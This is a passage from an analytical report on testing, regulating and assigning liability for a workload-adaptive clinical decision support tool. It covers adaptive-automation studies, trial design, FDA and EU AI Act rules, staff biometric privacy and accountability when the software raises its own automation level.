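Laboratory experiments outside medicine have used these stricter controls, with mixed results. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001), 36 people did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. The switches followed each person's EEG in the first group, schedules copied from the first group in the second, and random schedules in the third. The first group tracked more accurately and reported less workload than either of the others, which is good evidence that the timing of the switches can matter.

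Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later failed to find this advantage in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. They analysed data from 36 students who did a tracking task while managing fuel and watching for failures. The adaptive and yoked groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks or in reported workload. The adaptive system had no significant effect on situation awareness across the whole group, but it seemed to help students who tended to trust automation keep track of other instruments.

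In their second experiment, students could press a button for ten seconds of automatic tracking. They reported higher workload than a yoked group that got the same help without choosing it (73 against 61 out of 100), and they managed the fuel less well. Deciding when to get help apparently added to their work. But in *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), reported workload did not differ significantly whether a model or the players themselves adjusted the difficulty of a virtual-reality game.

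Comparing adaptive guidance with randomly chosen guidance can change the interpretation of a whole study. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), eight licensed pilots worked through a helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. A forehead sensor measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and a language model used the workload estimated from it to choose between visual, spoken and written guidance. For comparison, the pilots also worked in two other conditions, one with guidance in a randomly chosen form and one with only the checklist and error messages.

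Adaptive guidance kept pilots in the "optimal" range for perception more of the time than the checklist alone did, but random guidance did even better. Without the random arm, readers would probably have credited the adaptation with the improvement over the checklist. Adaptive guidance did best for working memory, and there was no significant difference for attention. These workload measures came from the same classifiers that guided the adaptation, so they are weak evidence of a benefit.

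The pilots' errors would matter more to a hospital than whether their brain states were optimal. Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with adaptive guidance, and errors did not differ significantly between adaptive and random guidance. The abstract mentions shorter completion times, but those differences were not significant either.

### Robots that respond to pupil size

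Aygun, Fu and colleagues compared adaptive automation with a non-adaptive version in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*. Pairs of people worked with two robots on a simulated space station. The people had to mark rock formations on a map and help repair damaged power tubes. For each repair, a person switched the tube off, a robot fixed it, and a person switched it back on.

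The non-adaptive robots patrolled the station and announced which wing contained a damaged tube. The adaptive robots did the same until either person's pupils indicated high workload. For the next 30 seconds, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded people to come. The software corrected pupil size for brightness, using a calibration in which each person watched a screen go from black to white.

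| Average per ten-minute trial | Non-adaptive robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.46 | 8.54 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.23 | 9.23 |
| Final station health | 37.08 | 47.92 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and practice doesn't explain them because about half the pairs worked with the adaptive robots first. Results on the map task did not differ significantly.

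The comparison is confounded because the adaptive robots also gave better information. "Alpha, left four" is more useful than "somewhere in Alpha", however busy the listener is, and a fixed robot could announce the tube's number and continue its patrol. Aygun and colleagues argue that robots permanently in the adaptive mode would have done worse, because a robot waiting beside one tube can't find others. That is plausible, but the robots already spent 80% of their time in that mode, and nobody tested robots that stayed in it all the time.

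The analysis also left out 11 of the 24 pairs. Technical faults ruled out eight, and Aygun and colleagues excluded three more because neither person's workload crossed the threshold, so the robots never adapted. Sessions like those three would also happen in ordinary use. If those three pairs had repaired the same number of tubes with both kinds of robot, including them would lower the average gain from 4.1 tubes to 3.3. A hospital trial should analyze everyone it assigned to the adaptive tool, including clinicians for whom the tool never changed level.

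### Real-time help for novice physicians

The test closest to a medical emergency examined real-time assistance during training. *When Seconds Count* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13 novice physicians to receive this assistance and 13 to work without it. They treated a virtual patient who was bleeding into the neck after thyroid surgery, and had three minutes to call for help, open the wound and remove the clot before the blood blocked the airway.

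The help began when at least two of three signals (heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin conductance) indicated stress. Depending on how each physician had answered a questionnaire, it could include a light that paced their breathing, less background noise, encouragement from a virtual nurse, or instructions for the next step. If the physician hesitated, the instructions became more detailed.

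Nine of the 13 physicians with help finished in time, compared with two of the 13 without it. Zhang and colleagues give no p-value for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about 0.015. Physicians with help also made fewer critical errors on average (0.31 against 0.77) and had lower NASA-TLX scores (51 against 65), but neither difference was significant. Their reported frustration was significantly lower.

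This is encouraging evidence for giving novices help in a crisis, but much weaker evidence for using sensors to trigger that help. All 13 physicians who received help triggered the system at about 60 seconds, when the script made the patient's heart rate and oxygen level suddenly worsen. A simple event trigger could have started the help at the same time. A third group with the same help but no sensors would have shown whether the sensors contributed anything.

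### A sequence of tests

If a hospital tests the tool in stages and sets the pass mark for each stage in advance, it can catch most problems before the tool affects a patient.

| Stage | What happens | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimator alone | Software estimates workload and controls nothing | It fails on new users or new days |
| 2. Silent run | The full switching rule runs on live data, but clinicians see no output from it | It would change level too often, or its advice is often wrong in busy periods |
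| 3. Simulation | Clinicians use every level, with planted errors and failures | They miss too many errors or recover badly |
| 4. Randomised trial | Clinicians use the adaptive tool or the best fixed one with real patients | Patients do worse, or nobody does better |
| 5. Monitoring | Everyone eligible uses the tool, and the hospital keeps checking it | Results leave the limits set before launch |

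In a silent run, the nausea software would record when it would have held a message and which drugs it would have ordered at level 4. Anaesthetists could then review a sample of those orders. They should judge each one without knowing how busy the operating theatre was.

The silent run also shows how much of the day the tool would spend at each level. Aygun and colleagues set their threshold two standard deviations above each person's average, which seems high enough to catch only rare peaks. The 80% probably arose because the software took the highest value in a 30-second window and changed the robots' behavior even if only one person was overloaded. A hospital would want to find such a problem before switching the tool on.

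Clinicians receive no help from the system during a silent run, so it can't reduce their workload. Any flickering caused by the feedback loop will therefore show up only in the simulator.

### Planting errors

In the simulator, every clinician should receive wrong advice at every level of automation the tool can use, in both calm and busy cases. If the researchers plant errors only at level 4, they can't tell whether clinicians catch fewer there than at level 3. The errors should include unsuitable drugs, missing warnings and advice for patients unlike those in the training data. Some cases should also include a lost sensor signal, a hand-back partway through a treatment and a change of anaesthetist.

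People watch an unreliable system more closely, so they catch a larger share of its errors. In the button experiment, Bailey and colleagues planted failures in an automated system that was supposed to correct abnormal readings. Students detected 91% of the failures when the automation failed 35% of the time, and 80% when it failed 10% of the time.

A simulation that includes extra errors to save time will make clinicians look more vigilant than they will be at work. If the real tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the simulated one should be wrong about that often in at least one part of the study. Matching that rate requires many participants. A clinician who reviewed 40 cases at one level of automation would see only two errors, so observing 95 errors at that level would take 48 clinicians.

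### How many decisions a trial needs

The failure that matters most, wrong advice at the high level, is rare:

expected failures = decisions × share made at the high level × share of those with wrong advice

If the high level of automation is active in 10% of decisions and wrong in 5% of those, 1,000 decisions contain only five such errors. If busy clinicians miss 60% of them, as assumed earlier, about three would go unnoticed.

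| Decisions in the trial | Wrong advice at the high level | Errors that clinicians miss | Chance of seeing no missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 5% |
| 11,613 | 58 | 35 | practically none |
| 38,000 | 190 | 114 | practically none |

A pilot with 200 decisions would more likely than not have no missed errors at the high level of automation. The vendor could truthfully report that result, but it would be very little evidence that the system is safe.

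The third row is the number of patients in the analysis of Utrecht's first nausea trial, which ran for almost two years. Even that many patients might not be enough to compare two levels of automation. If clinicians catch 60% of wrong advice at level 3 and 40% at level 4, a trial needs about 95 pieces of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five pieces of wrong advice per 1,000 decisions, that is 19,000 decisions per group, or 38,000 in all.

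The required number of decisions rises again if each anaesthetist works in only one group, because one person's decisions resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of relevant cases per clinician and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar one clinician's decisions are. With ten pieces of wrong advice per clinician and an ICC of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the trial needs about 72,000 decisions.

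Few hospitals can run a trial of that size for a nausea tool, but they can estimate the risk in two parts. The silent run estimates how often the advice is wrong in busy periods, and the simulator estimates how often clinicians miss wrong advice. Combining the two gives an estimate of the share of decisions at the high automation level in which clinicians miss an error. A committee can decide whether that share is acceptable before any patient takes part. The trial on real patients then measures benefits, common harms and problems that nobody thought to simulate.

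### Randomising the moment of switching

A micro-randomised trial can get more information from each clinician by randomising moments instead of people. Whenever the switching rule calls for a change of level, the software makes the change with a probability of one half. An anaesthetist who reaches the threshold 40 times will get the change about 20 times. The trial therefore compares busy moments with other busy moments in the same person's work, so differences in skill between anaesthetists matter much less.

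Randomising only the busy moments can't show that the level should vary, though. Consider two invented tools and the share of patients who get suitable nausea drugs on time:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Effect of raising the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, busy | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Tool A, quiet | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| Tool B, busy | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Tool B, quiet | 90% | 94% | +4 points |

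Both tools look equally good in busy moments. On this outcome, tool A should change level with workload, while tool B should stay at level 4 and drop the workload estimator. To tell them apart, a trial must randomise quiet moments as well as busy ones. It must also be larger, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many moments as detecting a single overall effect of the same size.

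This design suits short-lived changes, such as holding a message. One change can affect what happens at the next moment, so the researchers need to leave a gap between changes or allow for the overlap in the analysis. The design is poorly suited to moving in and out of level 4, because anaesthetists would never know whether the software was going to order the drugs. For level 4, it is safer to randomise whole operations and tell the anaesthetist beforehand which setting will be used. Loss of skill develops over months, so studying it requires different clinicians to use different tools for a long time.

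### Reporting the first live use

The randomised trial should start with a small, closely supervised period of live use. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this stage. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. For example, researchers have to describe the intended users and how the tool will fit into existing care.

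Two other guidelines cover the larger trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI applies to a trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI to its final report, which should cover how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what happened when it made errors.

A trial that follows a checklist is easier to judge, but it may still lack the right comparison arm. For an adaptive tool, researchers should also publish the complete switching rule, the time spent at each level of automation, the number of level changes per hour and the share of time without a usable workload reading. Without these details, another hospital can't tell whether it would be getting the same tool.

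### What to measure and record

Workload is the easiest result to improve, but it is the least sufficient evidence that the adaptation works and is safe, because a tool could lower workload by encouraging clinicians to stop checking. The main outcomes should therefore include what happens to patients and what clinicians miss.

| Outcome | How to measure it for the nausea tool | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
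| Patient harm | Vomiting within 24 hours, serious drug reactions, and delays in treating the bleeding | Counting only the benefit the tool was built to produce |
| Missed errors | The share of wrong orders that anaesthetists let through, and of suitable drugs that nobody ordered | Reporting overall accuracy, which hides rare errors |
| Recovery after hand-back | Time to the first correct action, and the largest error in dose | Reporting only averages |
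| Retained skill | Simulated cases without the tool, before launch and every six months | Testing only with the tool switched on |
| Workload | NASA-TLX ratings and a test of spare capacity | Using the same signal to trigger the tool and to judge it |

If a trial aims to show that patients do no worse while staff have less work, the researchers have to decide beforehand how much worse would be unacceptable, and then rule out a difference that large. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't do this, since a trial that is too small will usually produce one.

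None of these outcomes can be traced to the adaptation unless the software records the level at each decision. If the log shows only that the anaesthetist "accepted" a drug, an auditor can't tell whether they confirmed a recommendation at level 3 or failed to cancel an order at level 4. Each entry should include:

- the time, the patient, the clinician and the type of decision
- the level of automation, when it last changed, and who or what changed it
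- the workload estimate, the quality of its signals, and whether it was "unknown"
- the versions of the estimator, the switching rule and the clinical model
- the prediction or advice, and exactly what the screen displayed
- any held message, with its expiry time and what happened to it
- what the clinician opened, accepted, changed or cancelled, and how long it took
- any hand-back, including who accepted the task and when
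- during a trial, the randomised assignment and its probability
- what happened to the patient

The software should also log each time it checks whether to change level and doesn't. Without those entries, nobody can calculate how often the rule left the level unchanged when the clinician needed help.

### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passed its trial can later perform worse even if nobody changes its settings. A new patient monitor may produce more alarms, which raises the workload estimate and keeps the tool at level 4 for longer. Or the operating theatre may start taking sicker patients, for whom the advice is less accurate.

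Monthly checks should therefore look at the high level separately. Suppose reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen level 4 orders each month, expect five to be wrong, and investigate whenever they find ten or more. If the true error rate is still 5%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every three years. If it has doubled to 10%, they have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance within two. A lower threshold would find problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

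If a patient gets two doses because an anaesthetist misread the automation level, or the system hands a task back and nobody accepts it, the hospital should suspend the higher level that day, without waiting for the monthly count, and use the fixed tool until it understands the cause. This is safe only if staff have practised with the fixed tool.

The hospital can also keep measuring the benefit by randomly skipping a small share of the changes. For example, the software could immediately deliver one in ten of the messages it would normally hold. If clinicians and patients do just as well on those occasions after a year, the hospital can turn the adaptation off and stop maintaining it.

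## Meeting the rules on devices, staff monitoring and responsibility

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a finished version of the nausea tool. When the anaesthetist has time, the tool shows the patient's risk of vomiting (level 2) or suggests drugs for the anaesthetist to confirm (level 3). When a wristband on the anaesthetist signals overload, the tool orders the drugs itself unless someone cancels them (level 4). This is the riskier of the two designs that Kappen and colleagues suggested, so it raises more legal questions than a tool that only holds messages.

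### The US test for decision support

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and many devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exemption. It is not binding, but it shows which products FDA intends to regulate.

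A software function is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
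4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a workload-responsive tool to meet. Under the guidance, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), FDA considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice.

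Applied to the nausea tool, the criteria probably give these results:

| What the tool does | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows one risk score in a quiet period (level 2) | Fails, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if a single score is clinically appropriate | Passes if the reasons are clear | No authorisation needed |
| Offers a ranked list of drugs in a quiet period (level 3) | Passes | Passes if the reasons are clear | Not a device |
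| Names one pair of drugs when other pairs would also be reasonable (level 3) | Fails | May pass | Device |
| Offers a one-tap order during a haemorrhage (level 3) | Depends on the wording | Probably fails | Device |
| Places the order itself (level 4) | Fails | Fails | Device |

The same product can therefore meet the criteria for non-device software at a low level of automation but not at a high one. FDA accepts that a product may contain both device and non-device functions, and has a separate policy for assessing such products. The manufacturer would still need to determine whether level 4 is a device function before selling the tool with that level enabled.

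A manufacturer could object to the fourth row because nausea isn't an emergency, even if the patient is bleeding. FDA's position leaves some room for this argument. At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff said that software predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but that not all software concerning harm within 24 hours does. The criterion depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the advice. That is hard to argue for a one-tap order that appears only when the software detects that the anaesthetist is overloaded, and much easier for a tool that holds its message until the bleeding is under control.

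Lowering the level of automation doesn't stop every tool from being a device. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates. A ward alert of this kind is a device even at level 2, however much time the nurse has.

The tool may also fail the first criterion if its switching rule analyses the patient's continuous blood-pressure trace to detect bleeding, even while the tool shows only a risk score. Using a call for emergency blood as the trigger avoids this problem because the call is an entry in the record.

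The anaesthetist's wristband is harder to classify. FDA doesn't treat activity monitors as devices unless their makers intend them for a medical purpose, but it does regulate software that uses heart rate, sweating and eye movement from wearables to detect a heart attack or narcolepsy. A workload estimator could become a device in its own right if its vendor advertises it for finding sleep disorders in staff. Manufacturers can ask FDA for a view on a specific product before they apply for authorisation.

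To support independent review, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data and methods behind the advice, along with any missing or unexpected information about the patient. In its 2026 guidance, FDA adds that the display should put the most relevant facts first and make further detail available, to avoid information overload. FDA may ask for usability tests but doesn't specify which. A sensible first test would be to measure how long anaesthetists take to check an order in calm and busy simulated cases.

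### Whether a change of level is a change to the device

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device may have to apply to FDA again. It can avoid this for changes that FDA has already reviewed in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

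These plans cover modifications to the device. If FDA has authorised all three levels and the switching rule together, a move from level 3 to level 4 is most naturally part of the device's normal function, much as an infusion pump doesn't become a new product when it changes mode. Altering the rule, however, would be a modification.

| Event | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The tool moves to level 4 under the authorised rule | Normal function |
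| The tool recalculates an anaesthetist's baseline by an authorised method | Normal function, if the application described the method and its limits |
| The manufacturer retrains the workload estimator | Modification that could go in a plan |
| The manufacturer lowers the workload threshold for level 4 | Modification that could go in a plan with a fixed range and tests |
| The manufacturer lets level 4 order a new type of drug | Modification that probably needs a new application |

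Suppose the plan lets the manufacturer retrain the estimator once a year, provided that it correctly identifies at least 95% of moments without overload in clinicians it hasn't seen before. If the new version identifies 97%, the manufacturer can release it, as long as it also followed the plan's methods. If the new version identifies only 93%, the plan doesn't cover it. The manufacturer must then work out whether the change needs a new application, as staff explained in a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

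In device regulation, "adaptive" usually refers to a model that keeps learning after release. An FDA official said around the time of the December 2024 guidance that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled devices, according to MedTech Dive. A tool can change its level of automation many times a day without learning anything, so to avoid confusion, an application should describe exactly what changes.

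FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI, which would matter if a language model wrote the tool's advice. It published a discussion paper in August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper rates risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by the harm an error could cause. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that FDA also asks about conversational systems that become more directive as a conversation continues. A tool that raises its own level of automation poses much the same problem, and the cautious approach is to assess it at the highest level it can reach.

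FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* isn't policy, and the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments on it closed on 19 October. Hospitals that build their own tools may eventually get separate rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for a law covering AI that academic medical centres develop and use.

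### Devices and human oversight in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that informs decisions about treatment falls into class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body would therefore have to assess the nausea tool even at level 2. The tool might fall into a higher class because of a drug that can, very rarely, cause a fatal heart rhythm.

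The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a device that needs such an assessment. The seven-fact nausea formula might be too simple to count as AI by itself, but a trained workload classifier almost certainly counts.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must also suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting.

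At level 4, an anaesthetist who is managing a haemorrhage may never see the order, so a cancel button may not be enough to comply. The manufacturer would have to show that somebody can realistically catch a bad order. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they don't have to include the overloaded anaesthetist. A pharmacist or a second anaesthetist could review each order, although the hospital would have to pay for that person's time.

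The Act also treats AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behavior, or to allocate tasks according to individual behavior or personal traits. A workload estimate used only to delay a message about nausea is arguably outside this category. Sending the estimate to a manager, or using it to decide which nurse gets the next patient, would bring it much closer to this category. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using any high-risk system in the workplace, so this duty may apply anyway if the medical device rules make the system high-risk.

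The dates depend on which part of the Act applies:

| Rule | Original date | Latest date in the Commission's November 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | No delay |
| Duties for high-risk worker monitoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital should confirm the dates in the current consolidated Act before signing a contract, because the proposal moves the worker-monitoring duties by 16 months. It should also check the status of a December 2025 proposal that would remove medical devices from the direct scope of most high-risk duties.

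### Whether a workload estimate infers an emotion

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer whose system uses biometric data to detect when clinicians are overloaded therefore needs to know whether the Act counts overload as an emotion.

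The Act's preamble lists emotions such as anger, sadness and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of detecting tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A fatigue estimate therefore falls outside the ban. Workload isn't on either list, but it is closer to fatigue than to anger, so an estimate of workload alone probably falls outside the ban too.

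Inferring stress carries more legal risk. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly and excludes general monitoring of stress levels at work. A wristband can't reliably separate stress from workload, and calling the output "workload" won't reduce the risk if the software actually infers stress.

The training labels can create the same problem. Frustration is one of the six ratings in the NASA-TLX, so an estimator trained on the total score learns partly to predict an emotion. Developers can leave out that rating or train the estimator on a test of spare capacity instead, such as the buzzer task.

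A manufacturer could also argue that the tool exists to keep patients safe. To argue this convincingly, it would need evidence that the wristband prevents errors that a simpler trigger would not.

### The body signals of staff

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data. Recordings of an anaesthetist's heart or brain activity can reveal a medical condition, so a hospital should treat them as health data even if it wants only a workload score. The hospital then needs a legal basis for using personal data and a separate justification for using health data.

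Consent must be freely given, and an employee who fears being thought difficult can't easily refuse. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that employees are seldom in a position to give valid consent to an employer, and they applied this to health data from wearables. The hospital will probably need a justification in employment or health law instead, which varies between member states. It should also formally assess the risks to staff before the first recording.

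The GDPR's necessity requirement may be a bigger obstacle, because it lets an employer collect only the data it needs for its purpose. If a call for emergency blood is as good as a wristband at identifying when to change the level of automation, the hospital has little reason to collect heart data. Neither the suction trials nor the trial with novice physicians compared the two, so the hospital will struggle to show that the wristband is necessary.

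US law protects staff less consistently. The federal health privacy rule excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows compulsory medical examinations of current staff only when job-related and consistent with business necessity, but it is debatable whether a workload sensor counts as a medical examination. Some states have their own laws on biometric data.

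Staff have reason to worry about how a hospital might use these data. For example, a department head might promote one anaesthetist over another because their wristband shows fewer overloads, when they may just have had easier patients. The estimates are also poor evidence about individuals, since most overload signals can be false when overload is rare.

The same data could help staff if it were used for groups. If half the nurses on a ward show signs of overload every Monday night, the staff have an argument for another nurse. But managers could use a month of calm readings to justify removing a nurse, even though some experienced people look calm when they have no capacity left.

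A hospital that still wants the wristband should agree on safeguards with staff representatives first:

- The wristband calculates the estimate itself and deletes the raw signals within minutes.
- Managers can't see individual estimates, and nobody may use them for discipline, pay, promotion or shift assignments.
- Anyone can decline and use the fixed tool or an event trigger instead, without a note in their personnel file.
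- Staff can see their own estimates and mark them as wrong.
- Reports on staffing combine at least ten people and include other evidence, such as patient numbers and missed breaks.
- The hospital removes the wristband if a trial finds that it adds nothing to an event trigger.

Deleting the raw signals conflicts with the need to investigate accidents. A reasonable compromise is to keep the level of automation, the workload estimate and the reason for each change in a restricted safety log. The hospital should tell staff that it cannot promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over that log.

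### What physicians expect to answer for

Physicians already expect to take the blame for mistakes made with AI. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined tool that recommends drugs and doses. Each physician looked at a mock health-record screen and described how they would use it. The title quotes a participant who said they would be more comfortable prescribing after talking to a specialist and documenting the conversation.

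Even reading the advice made participants uneasy. The system records when they click through the official safety warnings on dangerous drugs, and they didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way. One was unsure what would happen in a lawsuit if they had ticked a box giving feedback on the tool, and another would email the medical director about an error instead of using the built-in feedback button. A hospital that relies on that button to find faults may therefore miss some.

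All but one participant said they would form their own view and check the guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation. Level 4 reverses this order, because the software has already acted by the time the anaesthetist looks. Participants also wanted to see professional guidelines, their own hospital's policy, material for explaining decisions to patients, and the names of people who could check the advice. A busy anaesthetist could get the advice checked if the tool connected them directly to a pharmacist.

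These are the views of 19 people recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and none of them used a working tool. They may also be wrong about liability law. But if anaesthetists believe they carry all the risk, they may refuse to use level 4 even where a court would blame someone else.

### A proposal for dividing authority

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a 2026 proposal by Pan, Liu and Liu, would divide accountability by what each party controls. Physicians would answer for their judgement in each case, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations.

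Their proposal also covers "cognitive workload shaping", which means limiting how much checking the software requires, without measuring anyone's workload. A reversible, low-risk task would need only a brief check, while a dangerous or uncertain one would need independent reasoning and sometimes a second reviewer.

Pan and colleagues would let software carry out some routine steps, such as scheduling follow-up appointments, within set rules. The physician would still choose the treatment, and AI output could never commit a patient to action by itself. A tool that orders nausea drugs unless someone cancels the order would break that rule.

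They would also adjust how much the software may do, but in the opposite direction from the nausea tool, reducing its authority if the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete. A haemorrhage would therefore reduce the software's authority just when the workload trigger would increase it. Their rule is safer for the treatment decision, but it leaves the anaesthetist with all the work, so it makes sense only if the nausea advice can wait or another person can help.

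The proposal is untested, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that extra checks could cause delays and alert fatigue. They would allow immediate action in emergencies, with a review afterwards. That exception could easily become routine in a trauma centre, so a hospital would need to count how often staff use it.

### When the software has raised its own level

Suppose the wristband signals overload, so the tool moves to level 4 and orders a drug that is unsafe for this patient's heart rhythm. The anaesthetist is treating the bleeding and doesn't notice. A nurse gives the drug, and the patient has a cardiac arrest.

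Responsibility should depend on what failed. Dividing it by control, as Pan and colleagues suggest, gives roughly this result:

| What went wrong | Who had the most control |
|---|---|
| The estimator signalled overload when the anaesthetist was free | The manufacturer, and the hospital if it skipped local testing |
| The tool ignored an ECG result that it had received | The manufacturer |
| The ECG result never reached the tool | Whoever built and maintained the data connection |
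| The hospital enabled level 4 for patients outside the tested range | The hospital |
| The anaesthetist saw the order, had time to check it and let it stand | The anaesthetist |
| Nobody had time to review the order | The manufacturer that designed level 4 this way and the hospital that allowed it |

A court won't necessarily follow this table. In a US malpractice case, it would ask whether the physician met the professional standard of care, and it could consider separate claims against the hospital or manufacturer. The anaesthetist could argue that any competent colleague would have dealt with the bleeding first. The patient's lawyer could reply that the anaesthetist had agreed before the operation to let the software place orders.

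In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and can make it easier for an injured person to prove that a technically complex product is defective. This strengthens a patient's claim against the manufacturer but leaves claims against the hospital or doctor under national law in place.

The wording of the log could affect the outcome, so the entry for this order should read "placed automatically, no review recorded", not "accepted". The contract should also require the manufacturer to hand over the version of the switching rule in use at the time, because without it nobody can establish why the level of automation changed.

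Before launch, the hospital should put this case to its lawyers, its insurer, the manufacturer and the anaesthetists, and get a written answer on who would pay and who would investigate. If the anaesthetist would be responsible for every order, including those they had no chance to see, the hospital should leave level 4 switched off.
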